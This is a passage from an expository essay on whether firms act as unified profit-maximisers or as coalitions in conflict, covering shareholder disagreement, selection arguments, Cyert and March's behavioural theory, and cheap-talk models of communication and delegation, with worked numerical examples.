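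*Value Maximization As An Ex-Post Consistent Firm Objective When Markets are Incomplete* (2006) argues that both rules are consistent with shareholders' preferences once trading has taken place. Zierhut and Hara accept a version of this for Drèze's rule: after trading, no change of plan with side payments could make all the shareholders better off. But they object that Hart and Grossman's rule can leave all the original owners worse off than another plan with suitable side payments would. This can happen because the owners may have wrong beliefs about how the market would price an untried plan, and the rule builds those beliefs into the firm's objective.

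Owners can also disagree because of what else they own. Suppose an investor has equal stakes in both of Cournot's firms. If the first firm cuts its output from 30 to 15 while the second keeps producing 30, the price rises from $40 to $55. The first firm's profit falls by $225 and the second's rises by $450, so the investor gains, while a shareholder who owns only the first firm loses. If all the owners held equal stakes in both firms, they would all want the firms to act together as a monopoly. A model with two separate profit-maximisers would then be wrong even though each firm's owners agreed.

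It is less clear that managers would act on such wishes. Azar and Ribeiro describe an industry of four firms with the same 1,000 shareholders, each of whom owns 0.1% of the industry. In the usual model of common ownership, managers maximise a weighted sum of their shareholders' interests, so these four firms would behave like a monopoly. Azar and Ribeiro find this implausible because such scattered owners would have little power over managers. In their own model, managers hold shares in the firm they run and would maximise its profit if left alone, but they are worse off when shareholders vote against them. Their estimates from US airline fares fall between own-firm profit maximisation and the usual common-ownership model. Defenders of the profit-maximising firm could reply that weak owners do little harm to the assumption if managers want their own firm's profit anyway, but this reply relies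 on an assumption about managers instead of an argument about owners.

Some owners care about more than money. In a 1970 magazine article, Friedman argued that executives should run a company as its owners wish, which he thought would generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Hart and Zingales accept that a company should serve its owners, but ask what happens if the owners also mind the harm it does to others.

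In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one. Suppose the dirty action earns $100 million and does $40 million of damage to outsiders, while the clean one earns $90 million and does none. Each owner gives the damage a weight *λ* between 0 (indifference) and 1 (as much weight as profit). An owner votes for the clean action if

$$90>100-40\lambda$$

and so if *λ* is greater than 1/4. Yet the dirty company has the higher market value. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for decisions in which they have a part, so they will pay full price for shares in a company that someone else has made dirty. The share price therefore does not show how the owners would vote.

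Friedman's supporters have a good reply when shareholders can do as much good with the money as the company can. If a company gives $10 million to a charity that does $10 million worth of good, its shareholders could have received the money and given it away themselves, so in the model no owner would vote for the company to give. The reply fails when individuals cannot easily undo the harm a company does. Hart and Zingales use the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who worry about such killings may achieve more by stopping the sales than by spending their dividends on gun control. Friedman's supporters also say that governments should deal with such harms, but Hart and Zingales doubt that politics is efficient enough, and they note that a regulation requiring companies to treat workers with dignity would be hard to write.

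A firm whose owners have social aims can still act like one person. If the owners vote by shares and differ only in *λ*, the firm will make the same choice as a single owner with the median *λ*. But that owner would sometimes turn down the plan with the highest market value, and in those cases the usual model would still predict the wrong choice. Hart and Zingales also mention owners who have other dealings with the firm. A General Motors shareholder who buys its cars may want low prices, and one who works there may want high wages.

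### Competition as a substitute for agreement

Another defence relies on competition between firms, whatever their members want. In his 1953 essay, Friedman argued that firms whose behaviour matches profit maximisation will prosper and expand, whether that behaviour comes from calculation, habit or chance. Other firms will lose resources and survive only with outside money. If this is right, a firm whose divisions work against one another should do worse than one whose divisions cooperate. An economist could then treat the surviving firms as single profit-seekers without studying how they work internally.

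Three years earlier, Alchian (1950) had made a more cautious argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible results, and one action may offer a higher average profit with a greater risk of loss. A manager therefore can't choose between actions simply by aiming to maximise profit. But firms still survive or fail by their results. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where people will still be travelling later, even though none of the travellers planned well.

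Alchian applied this to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that already used less labour for each unit of capital will now have lower costs than the others and be more likely to survive. The industry's average use of labour will fall, as the textbook predicts, even though no firm has changed its workforce.

The argument supports a weaker conclusion than Friedman drew from it. In Alchian's version, firms survive if they make a profit, and the profit need not be the largest possible. He compares them to runners in a race, which the fastest wins "even if all the competitors loaf". If every firm in an industry suffers from infighting, those with the least will do well, but they may still be far from acting as one. Long survival is also not good evidence of sound management, because it can result from luck. Alchian borrowed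 an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and each pair tosses a coin until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

Winter tested Friedman's claim in a doctoral dissertation finished in 1964, using simple models of an industry whose firms grow or shrink with their success. Whether selection led to profit maximisation depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. A hypothetical example shows how much such assumptions can matter. Suppose united firms earn 10% a year on their capital, divided firms earn 8%, both reinvest everything, and each kind starts with half of the industry's capital. The united firms would need about 120 years to reach a 90% share. If fiercer competition made the divided firms lose 10% a year instead,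 the united firms would reach that share in 11 years.

This assumes that united firms stay united. If 2% of each kind's capital switches to the other kind every year, perhaps because new executives arrive, the united firms' share in the milder case will level off at about 60%. Selection can build up a trait only if firms keep it or others copy it. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and gave conventional markups and "proper" advertising policies as examples of what firms copy. It must be much harder for outsiders to see how a rival settles arguments between its divisions than to see its markup.

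*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes several ways in which selection can go wrong:

- In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time, very good results come to reflect luck more than skill, and selection can favour less skilled firms.
- William Barnett found that large organisations can survive despite being weak competitors, which he attributed to institutional advantages that protect them from failure.
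- Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison found that a weaker strategy can hold its place against a stronger one if it gains enough of a foothold early.

Defenders can fall back on Alchian's own position, which is that economists can predict which way an industry will move after a tax or wage change without assuming that firms are at their best possible position. They need only assume that firms vary somewhat and that those suited to the new conditions have an advantage. Critics also have to offer an alternative that predicts better if theories are judged by their predictions, as Friedman proposed. That is a fair demand, but the selection argument has to be tested too. It gives a reason to expect firms to behave as profit-maximisers, but economists still have to check whether they do.

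Alchian's position is also of limited use to strategy researchers, who mostly want to know why one firm does better than another. It yields predictions about the average firm in an industry, and Alchian said it does not imply that any particular firm will change. The position depends on the threat of elimination, and a university or a government department may face no comparable threat.

### Studying rivalry without looking inside

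The remaining argument is about the questions researchers ask. Benner, Kapoor and Shaver (2024), in *Units (and Levels) of Analysis in Strategy Research*, hold that strategy research is centrally about how firms create value and capture it as profit. Several partners on a platform may create value together, but researchers still have to ask how much of it each firm keeps, which shows up in that firm's profits or share price. Of the 75 invited strategy scholars who completed their survey, 97% said they did firm-level research.

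This is a good reason to measure profit firm by firm, but not to treat each firm as a single decision-maker. Benner and colleagues themselves describe research that uses founders' previous experience in the industry to explain why new ventures survive, even though survival is an outcome of the whole venture.

Cournot's model is a more direct test, because what happens inside one firm can change how both compete. Suppose the managers of the first firm care only about its revenue, perhaps because their bonuses depend on sales, and the second firm's managers know this. The first firm's managers ignore the $10 unit cost and choose *q*<sub>1</sub> = (100 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)/2. The second firm still maximises profit. The results are as follows, with outputs and profits rounded.

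| | First firm's output | Second firm's output | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 30 | 30 | $900 | $900 |
| First firm maximises revenue | 36.7 | 26.7 | $978 | $711 |

An analyst who assumed that both firms maximised profit would get the price, both outputs and both profits wrong. The selection argument also fails here, because the firm that ignores its costs earns more than the profit-maximiser. Its rival expects it to produce a lot and so produces less. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analysed this effect in 1987 and showed that owners may pay managers to pursue something other than profit.

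The revenue-seeking firm can still be treated as a single actor with a different aim. This keeps the model almost as simple, with one chooser and one equation per firm. Csaszar and Eklund's organisational utility function is a repair of this general kind. Simplicity is a sensible reason to begin with one chooser, since a model of two firms with five executives each would need ten sets of preferences and two decision rules. But the equations are just as easy to solve with the wrong aim, and in this example the analyst can learn the right one only by finding out how the first firm pays its managers.

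## The case for seeing the firm as a coalition in conflict

The revenue-seeking firm in Cournot's model still has a single aim, which its owners chose when they set the managers' bonuses. Cyert and March doubted that most firms have a single aim. March had trained as a political scientist, and in his 1962 paper "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" he described the executive as a "political broker" among people who want different things. He and Cyert developed the idea in their 1963 book, *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. If only individuals have goals, any aim a firm appears to have must come from bargaining among its members.

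### How bargaining sets the goals

An economist could accept all this and still treat the firm as one actor. Members who can pay one another should pick the plan with the highest total value and then divide the proceeds, as the two partners did over the boom plan. The firm would then have one aim, and members would bargain only over their shares.

Gibbons explains why Cyert and March rejected this. Side payments inside a firm include money, authority and personal treatment, and many are commitments about policy. In Gibbons's example, the dean of a business school wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting. The promise also changes what the school will try to do. If the dean had made a deal with the finance professors instead, the same faculty would have had a different goal.

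People could use money to separate the two questions if everyone could sign binding contracts about future decisions. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a coalition's gains according to what each member adds, assumes that such contracts are possible. Gibbons thinks this limits its use inside organisations, where people often cannot write them. The dean, for example, could not realistically sign an enforceable agreement covering every appointment for the next ten years.

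Executives cannot count on obedience either. Chester Barnard wrote in 1938 that good executives do not issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend much more time and energy managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world. Gibbons notes that most economic models leave this work out, because in them whatever the boss decides simply happens.

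### How a firm acts without settling its quarrels

Firms with unreconciled goals still set prices, hire people and ship goods. Cyert and March called the way firms manage this the quasi-resolution of conflict. A quarrel over inventory can illustrate its several parts.

A firm makes heaters. Each heater in stock costs $20 a month to store, and the firm loses $100 of profit on each order it cannot fill. Monthly demand is equally likely to be any number from 400 to 1,000, and the firm tops up its stock to a fixed level at the start of each month. The head of sales wants a large stock, because customers complain to sales when the heaters run out. The head of production wants a small one, because storage comes out of production's budget.

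A single profit-seeker would stock 880 heaters. At that number, the chance of needing the last one has fallen to 20%, and 20% of $100 just covers the $20 storage cost.

The real firm first divides the problem among its departments. Sales tracks lost orders, and production tracks storage costs. Under this arrangement, called local rationality, each department deals sensibly with its own part, and nobody has to decide how much to spend on storage to avoid disappointing a customer.

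Each department also has a target it considers good enough, which Cyert and March called an acceptable-level decision rule. Sales will accept running out in one month in three, which requires a stock of at least 800 heaters. Production will accept a storage bill of $18,000, which allows up to 900. Any stock between 800 and 900 satisfies both, so the two heads can agree on a number even though they have different priorities. If they settle on 800, the firm earns about $530 a month less than it would at 880.

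Suppose demand rises by 150 heaters a month. Sales needs at least 950 and production's limit is still 900, so no stock level satisfies both. The firm responds by attending to its goals in sequence. When customers complain, it raises the stock to 950. The storage bill goes over the limit, and once the complaints have died down, somebody notices the bill and cuts the stock to 900. The heaters run out in five months out of twelve, customers complain again, and the stock goes back up.

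The firm can end the quarrel with slack, which is whatever it spends on its members beyond what it needs to spend to keep running. In a good year, for example, it might rent a second warehouse, leave the rent out of production's budget and hold 1,100 heaters.

| Heaters in stock | Why the firm holds this number | Monthly storage cost | Monthly profit lost, compared with the best stock |
|---|---|---|---|
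| 900 | It is attending to the storage bill | $18,000 | $1,410 |
| 950 | It is attending to lost orders | $19,000 | $530 |
| 1,030 | A single profit-seeker is in charge | $20,600 | $0 |
| 1,100 | It can afford to satisfy both heads | $22,000 | $410 |

If a quarrel between departments keeps a firm at 900 half the time and at 950 the other half, the firm loses about $970 a month. The oversized stock costs it less than half of that. In a bad year, the firm can also cut the extra stock before it takes anything essential from either department.

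An economist who modelled the heater firm as one profit-seeker would correctly predict that stock goes up when demand does. But they would get the level wrong, and could not explain why the stock keeps moving between 900 and 950 while demand and costs stay the same.

In *Content and process*, a review of research on conflict in organisations, Gaba and Joseph (2023) stress that these arrangements leave the underlying disagreement in place. Splitting a problem between departments also works best when each can act without disrupting the other, but the heater firm's departments share one stock. Some companies instead hold all their managers accountable for all the goals. The Strategic Management Society's *Moving from Purpose to Objectives to Performance* cites Best Buy and Veolia as companies that seem to thrive this way, despite the conventional advice to give each manager one clear objective.

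### Simon's question and March's

Herbert Simon, who wrote *Organizations* (1958) with March, started by asking how organisations can run railways and build aircraft when their members have only bounded rationality, his term for the limits on people's knowledge, attention and time. In Gibbons's summary, Simon asked why organisations are more rational than their members, while March asked why they are less rational.

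Simon answered that organisations break large problems into pieces small enough for one person and pass information between the people working on them. Gibbons finds this close in spirit to team theory, which also focuses on the costs of handling information. March answered that sensible people with conflicting aims can produce behaviour that would look foolish in a single person. The heads of sales and production each have a good reason for every change they ask for, yet the firm keeps returning to where it started.

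Gibbons thinks an organisation can be both more and less rational than its members, but finds March's question more useful for understanding real organisations. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a firm has specialised departments to save thought, as Simon would expect, or to keep people with different aims out of each other's way. Henrich Greve, who has used company data to test the idea that firms take goals in turn, wrote in 2008 that this practice also serves both purposes, reducing mental effort and political strife.

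### Why researchers stopped studying conflict

Researchers call the tradition that Simon, Cyert and March founded the Carnegie School, after the Pittsburgh institute where they worked. In 2007 Giovanni Gavetti, Daniel Levinthal and William Ocasio reviewed it and identified four pillars: bounded rationality, specialised decision-making structures, conflict of interest and cooperation among members, and behaviour based on routines. Later work had concentrated on routines and how firms search for solutions when they miss a target. Levinthal and Pham (2024), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, report that Gavetti and his colleagues regarded power and politics as a "missing pillar" of the school.

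Conflict inside firms is hard to observe. Top managers rarely fight in the open, and Gaba and Joseph find that researchers mostly infer conflict from the situation, such as a firm having two goals that compete for money. Only a few case studies look at it directly. One is Joseph and Wilson's (2018) study of Motorola, where head office and the division developing a new technology saw the technology as an opportunity, while an established unit saw it as a threat. The two units competed for customers and company resources until Motorola separated them, after which each could concentrate on its own technology.

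The theory was also hard to test, because a new coalition can form around every decision and someone may give way on one issue to gain influence over another. Zhang and Greve (2019), in *Dominant coalitions directing acquisitions*, write that many scholars find the theory realistic but difficult to turn into specific predictions. Many researchers instead studied things they could measure, such as the average background of a company's top managers.

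Even research on competing goals has tended to leave out the people who compete over them. Studies of sequential attention usually assume that the order of priority is stable and uncontested, which Gaba and Joseph call a strong assumption. Under that assumption, the firm is again a single actor working through a list of goals. Similarly, many psychologists in the 1990s turned to studying disputes among people who share a goal. People with the same goal can also come into conflict because they have different information, as may have happened at Motorola, but Joseph and Gaba (2020) found in *Organizational Structure, Information Processing, and Decision Making* that research on organisational structure had paid little attention to this either.

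### A model with power in it

Researchers have tried several times to put conflict back into the theory of the firm. *A Behavioral Resource-Based View of the Firm* combined Cyert and March's ideas about slack and conflict with Edith Penrose's 1959 theory of how firms use their spare resources. Scott Ganz (2023) modelled groups with different agendas and showed that their disputes can lead an organisation to explore more options. Because enough groups must then agree to a change, the organisation doesn't abandon good policies too easily.

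Levinthal and Pham added unequal power. Their simulated company has three divisions, each of which sells in its own market and sets seven yes-or-no policies. Head office chooses one policy that all divisions share, such as which core technology to invest in, and the measure used to judge them, such as growth or net income. A division in a young market looks good when judged on growth but poor when judged on income. In each period, every division tries changing one of its own policies and keeps the change if it helps. The company then reconsiders one of the company-wide choices.

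Levinthal and Pham compared two ways of making that choice. In the political version, each division backs the option that suits it now, and its vote is weighted by its share of the company's performance. (They cite a 1974 study by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who found that the best predictor of a university department's power was its share of outside grant money.) In the other, a well-meaning leader picks the option that gives the company the highest total performance, taking the divisions' current policies as given.

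When markets were stable, the leader did better. Powerful divisions chose the performance measure that made them look good, which raised their measured performance and gave them even more power. When goal conflict was high, the company kept the measure it happened to start with about 85% of the time.

Levinthal and Pham then made one randomly chosen market grow steadily until it was 21 times its original size. The political company now did better than the well-meaning leader, provided that conflict over the yardstick was low or moderate. The leader first changed strategy about 35 to 48 periods later than the political company. The best time to change was when the divisions that would gain from it accounted for 50% of the total market. The political company changed at 60 to 65%, and the leader at more than 75%.

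The leader is slow to change strategy because every division has already adjusted its policies to the old one. Suppose a switch would immediately raise the growing division's performance by 2 and lower the other two divisions' combined performance by 3. A leader who adds up gains and losses will refuse. If the growing division accounts for 60% of the company's performance, politics will force the switch through, and the company may be better off once every division has adjusted to the new strategy. When Levinthal and Pham tested this explanation by removing the divisions' ability to adjust, politics did worse at every level of conflict.

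This is consistent with the result that selfish members can never beat the best team plan, because the leader in the model is not following that plan. A leader who could foresee how the divisions would adjust would switch earlier. Real leaders may not foresee this, so a researcher who models a firm as one well-meaning chooser cannot assume that the model's outcome is an upper limit on how well a divided firm could do.

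In the political version of the simulation with stable markets, all three divisions ended up favouring the existing technology nearly 80% of the time, because they had built their own policies around it. An interviewer at such a company would find that its managers agreed about its technology, and might wrongly conclude that they had always been a team.

### Airlines, French factories and Chinese boards

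Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve looked for the effects of conflicting goals in the airline industry. After an accident, an airline can make its fleet safer by replacing aircraft that seem risky with more reliable models, but it often has to sell at a discount and buy at a premium. Gaba and Greve combined passenger fleet records with the accident histories of airlines around the world, counting only accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. They describe the results in *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, published by INSEAD Knowledge.

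Among airlines with above-average safety records, the less profitable ones increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident and the more profitable ones by 29%. Among airlines with below-average records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell than those with high profits.

This is the reverse of what a simple version of sequential attention would suggest. If airlines attended to profit first and safety only afterwards, an airline short of profit should have reacted less to an accident. Gaba and Greve argue that managers of a struggling airline worry about its survival, which another accident could threaten. That is plausible, but a single owner worried about bankruptcy would behave the same way. The study is good evidence that airlines do not pursue safety and profit independently, but much weaker evidence that different people inside the airlines were fighting for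 different goals.

Obloj and Sengul (2020), in *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?*, had unusual data on both the objectives French manufacturers pursued and how they performed on them. They tested whether a firm does better on a measure when it makes that measure an objective, and worse as it adds other objectives. This held for most objectives but not all. Gaba and Joseph report that having more objectives hurt firms' results on market share, costs and exports, but not on revenue or margins. Obloj and Sengul also found that pursuing several objectives eased the trade-offs between them.

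Here too, a single overworked manager would produce much the same pattern, since anyone with six targets has less time for each. The study shows that a model with one objective leaves out something that affects performance. It cannot show whether performance suffers because people have too little time for each target or because their loyalties are divided.

Zhang and Greve came closest to testing the coalition view, because they started from the individual decision-makers. They studied acquisitions by listed Chinese companies between 2000 and 2012, when some directors had built their careers under state control and others in competitive markets. They expected directors to prefer the kind of deal they understood from experience, and to look for allies on the board.

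A coalition's chance of winning depends on more than its initial size. On a board of nine, four directors with state backgrounds are a minority, but if three others have market backgrounds and two lean neither way, the four need to win over only one colleague. Zhang and Greve therefore estimated the strength of each potential coalition from the size of its core group, its members' commitment and status, and the number of uncommitted directors it might recruit. They also expected coalitions to matter most when a company's performance was above or below its target, because boards then look for something to change. As they predicted, a board's potential coalitions helped to explain which type of company it bought.

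This is harder to explain with a single chooser, though doubts remain. Zhang and Greve inferred the coalitions from directors' careers rather than observing them form. A state owner that wanted a certain kind of acquisition might also have appointed directors with suitable backgrounds, in which case the board's make-up would partly reflect the owner's aim. And directors with different careers may all want the company to prosper but disagree about which deals will achieve it. They would then share an objective, as in a team, but not the common beliefs that Radner's definition also requires.

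### Explaining after the fact

The main objection to the coalition view is that it can explain almost any decision once the decision is known. If the heater firm raises its stock, sales must have prevailed, and if it cuts the stock, production must have. The evidence on competing goals gives this objection some support. In a 2016 study that Gaba and Joseph describe, Timothy Rowley and colleagues found that companies with poor profits and a poor rating for corporate governance were the least likely to adopt the practices that the rating rewarded. Low profits made those companies less responsive to their second goal but made airlines more responsive to safety. A theory in which firms rank their goals can account for both results, but only if the researcher knows the ranking in advance. Slack raises a similar difficulty. Gaba and Joseph concede that the theory does not make clear when a firm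 will use its spare resources to reduce internal conflict and when it will use them for innovation.

Defenders of the coalition view can reply that the unitary-actor assumption is just as flexible if researchers can choose the firm's aim after seeing what it did. They can also point out that Cyert and March went beyond description. Their book contains a computer model of two competing firms, which *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* later used to work out how changing one routine in one firm would affect prices, profits, market shares and the handling of conflict. Levinthal and Pham's simulation also yields the testable prediction that, when markets shift, companies run by internal politics will change strategy sooner than those run for the common good, unless their divisions' goals conflict sharply.

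Zhang and Greve give the most practical answer, since a researcher can use their method to identify the likely coalitions before the board votes. They predict these coalitions by assuming that directors' careers show what they will want. Cyert and March's theory was looser, because it let people trade their support on one issue for influence on another. If a director with a market background backed a state-style acquisition in return for a say in the next appointment, that would fit the 1963 theory but count against the 2019 prediction.

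## What happens to information when members have their own aims

People who disagree about a decision also have reasons to disagree about the facts. Cyert and March expected members to slant what they tell one another to steer decisions. Gibbons credits them with also seeing that listeners who expect bias will correct for it, which Cyert and March called "interpretive adjustment". Economists took up the problem around 1981, and it became central to the incentive view.

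In a team, the value of a communication channel depends on how much information it can carry and the resources needed to run it. If members have their own aims, its value also depends on what the listener will do with the message. A weekly report that would be very useful in a team may convey very little in a real firm, even if everyone has time to write and read it.

### Two divisions that exaggerate

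The earlier example of two divisions with a joint loss shows how this happens. Here *a* is a division's design and *t* is the design its own market would prefer. If the divisions share an aim and tell head office everything they know, the best designs are *a*<sub>1</sub> = (2*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>)/3 and *a*<sub>2</sub> = (*t*<sub>1</sub> + 2*t*<sub>2</sub>)/3, and the expected joint loss is 2/3.

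Now suppose that each division bears the cost of fitting its own market badly and half the cost of the mismatch. Division 1's loss is

$$L_1=(a_1-t_1)^2+\tfrac12(a_1-a_2)^2$$

and division 2's is the mirror image, so the two still add up to the joint loss. The divisions send reports *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> to head office, which believes them and applies the team's rule. Division 1 does not know what division 2 will report, but expects it to be 0 on average. Leaving out a part that division 1 cannot affect, its expected loss is

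$$\left(\tfrac23 r_1-t_1\right)^2+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac13 r_1\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives *r*<sub>1</sub> = 4*t*<sub>1</sub>/3. Head office moves the design only two-thirds of the way towards what division 1 reports, because it also cares about division 2. Division 1 wants it to move further, so it exaggerates its report by a third. It doesn't exaggerate more because that would push the two designs too far apart, and division 1 bears half of the resulting loss.

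Division 2 reasons in the same way. The designs become (8*t*<sub>1</sub> + 4*t*<sub>2</sub>)/9 and (4*t*<sub>1</sub> + 8*t*<sub>2</sub>)/9, and the expected joint loss rises from 2/3 to 22/27, or about 0.81. Both divisions are worse off than if both had been honest. The table gives the expected losses, with division 1's first.

| | Division 2 is truthful | Division 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Division 1 is truthful | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.46, 0.28 |
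| Division 1 exaggerates | 0.28, 0.46 | 0.41, 0.41 |

Division 1 does better by exaggerating, whatever division 2 does. The firm loses 22% more than the team, even though both have the same people, facts and reporting lines.

A head office that noticed the pattern might multiply every report by three-quarters. But division 1 still wants head office to believe 4*t*<sub>1</sub>/3, so it would now report 16*t*<sub>1</sub>/9. The division would exaggerate more if the discount were bigger, so no fixed discount would give head office the true value.

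### What a sceptical listener can learn

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what can survive between a biased speaker and a listener who expects bias. A sender knows the state of the world, and a receiver who does not know it must choose an action that affects them both. The sender's message is cheap talk: it costs nothing, nobody can check it, and the sender's interests differ from the receiver's. They proved that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the true state is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one.)

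Suppose the state *t* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver wants an action equal to *t*, the sender wants *t* + 0.1, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal. If the receiver believed whatever number the sender reported, a sender who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The receiver therefore can't trust a precise report but can trust a vague one, because vague reports don't let the sender exaggerate by a small amount.

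Let the sender say "low" if *t* is below some cutoff *x* and "high" if it is above. A receiver who hears "low" chooses the middle of that interval, *x*/2, and one who hears "high" chooses (1 + *x*)/2. The cutoff holds only if a sender at exactly *x* is indifferent between the two words, which means that the sender's ideal action must lie halfway between the receiver's two responses:

$$x+0.1=\tfrac12\left(\frac{x}{2}+\frac{1+x}{2}\right)$$

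The solution is *x* = 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender who sees 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either choice. A sender who sees 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so that sender honestly says "low".

The same condition rules out a third word. With a constant bias, each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Three intervals would have a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the range is only 1. If the bias were 0.25 or more, even two words would be too many, so the sender could tell the receiver nothing.

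The receiver's expected loss is 0.083 with no message, 0.031 with the two words and 0 with an honest sender. If the receiver let the sender decide, the action would always be 0.1 too high, and the loss would be only 0.01. The receiver can therefore do better by letting a mildly biased expert decide than by asking the same expert for advice. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that this is often true.

In the two-division firm, the bias grows as a division's market becomes more unusual. A division with an ordinary market (*t* = 0) has no reason to exaggerate. If every market condition within a fixed range is equally likely, the firm is a special case of the model in Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008). With a variance of 1, the range runs from −1.73 to 1.73. Their formula puts the positive cutoffs between messages at 0.58, 0.19, 0.06 and so on,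 each a third of the one before, and the negative cutoffs mirror them. Head office therefore learns a lot about small departures from the ordinary but very little about large ones. All conditions above 0.58, which make up two-thirds of the positive range, produce the same message.

With these reports and a sceptical head office, the expected joint loss is 10/13, or about 0.77, compared with 0.81 for a gullible head office and 0.67 for a team. Communication still helps despite the conflict, since even a perfectly loyal team would lose 1.00 if its members could not talk.

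That figure assumes the most profitable equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the divisions send uninformative reports and head office ignores them, and neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Alonso and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that an organisation reaches the most profitable equilibrium, but cheap-talk theory does not guarantee it.

### Who should decide

In a team that can share all its information, it doesn't matter who chooses the designs, because head office and the divisions would choose the same ones and lose 2/3 either way. Rantakari (2007) points out in *Essays in Organizational Economics* that a team-theoretic model of specialisation has no explicit role for authority because it treats the quality of communication as fixed. Once members have their own aims, giving someone the right to decide changes what other people tell them.

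Business historians and managers had long disagreed about whether coordination needs a strong centre. Alfred Chandler thought a large company without a managerial hierarchy was little more than a federation of offices. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, left its division managers in charge and brought them together in committees. The General Technical Committee he set up in 1923 let engineers from different divisions swap ideas but had no power over what any division did.

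Alonso and colleagues compared the two arrangements. Under centralisation, the division managers report to a head office that wants the highest total profit and chooses both designs. Under decentralisation, the managers send each other messages and then each chooses one design. The researchers found that managers always tell head office more than they tell each other, because each manager's aims are closer to head office's than to the other manager's. But head office knows only what the managers tell it, while a manager who decides locally already knows the local market.

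The table applies their formulas to the example. As before, *k* is the weight on mismatch in the joint loss, and each division bears half of the loss from mismatch. The last two columns give the share of the uncertainty about a market that remains after the manager's message.

| *k* | Loss: team that shares everything | Loss: head office decides | Loss: divisions decide | Uncertainty left after a report to head office | Uncertainty left after a message to the other division |
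|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 3% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 8% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 12% | 17% |

As matching becomes more important, the managers exaggerate more in their reports to head office because they expect it to impose a compromise. Their messages to each other become more informative because each manager can count on the other to pay attention. In the team, a greater need to match only made communication more valuable, but here it also changes how much the managers reveal.

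These managers care only about their own division's loss, so head office makes better decisions than they do unless *k* is small. But Alonso and colleagues proved that if managers give the other division's profit at least about 65%, but less than 100%, of the weight they give their own, the divisions should decide, however important coordination is. Such managers choose nearly the right designs themselves, while head office would still be working from coarse reports. A strong need for coordination is therefore not by itself a reason to centralise.

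In that model, the two divisions have the same need to match each other's decisions. In Rantakari (2008), *Governing Adaptation*, one division may need the other far more than the other needs it, and the best structure may then treat them differently. Suppose that one division makes phones and another makes chargers that are useless unless they fit. Under the earlier version of the model in Rantakari's thesis, if the charger division cares about almost nothing but the fit, the firm should let the phone division choose both designs. The phone division will ignore the charger division's other wishes, but those are weak, and the decisions don't depend on anyone persuading anyone else. In other cases of unequal need, head office should take over only one of the two decisions.

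All of this depends on head office being unable to commit in advance to exactly how it will use each report. If it could, it could copy the outcome of any decentralised arrangement, so centralising would never be worse. It might also pay managers in ways that reward honesty. Alonso and colleagues assume that a firm can commit only to who decides. This seems fair for decisions that are hard to specify, such as a product design, but less so for recurring ones, such as how many heaters to stock.

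Delegation can go wrong even when nobody lies. In the laboratory experiment in *Managing Uncertainty* (Hamman and Martínez-Carrasco, 2021), a manager hires two workers with different specialities, each represented by a point on a line from 0 to 1. Each worker then receives a random task, also a point on that line, and the task's cost to the firm is its distance from the speciality of the worker who does it. The workers can see both tasks, while the manager sees each one only with some probability. If the manager delegates, the workers swap tasks only if both agree, so one worker can block a swap that would save the firm money.

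With the best workers for each arrangement, the paper's formulas give an average cost of 0.41 when the workers decide. When the manager decides, it is 0.39 with perfect information and 0.50 with none. The manager should therefore delegate unless they have more than about an 82% chance of seeing each task. A manager who delegates should also hire workers who are further apart, at about 0.27 and 0.73, because similar workers block more swaps.

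Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, use the FBI as an example of the same trade-off. Its field agents had to split their time between solving their own cases and working with others to spot wider patterns. Decentralisation made the FBI good at solving cases, but Garicano and Rayo think it was crucial to the intelligence failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They offer such examples as parables, not proof. They also cite more systematic evidence, including a 2012 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that firms decentralise more where trust is higher. That fits the prediction about less selfish managers, though being left to make decisions may also lead people to trust each other more.

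*Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015), a theoretical paper, found that a centralised firm can be better at adapting to local information than a decentralised one, even when local managers know more and conflicts of interest are negligible. A firm facing tougher competition may therefore have reason to centralise, even if it needs to adapt more quickly.

### Lobbying, and rules that keep people out

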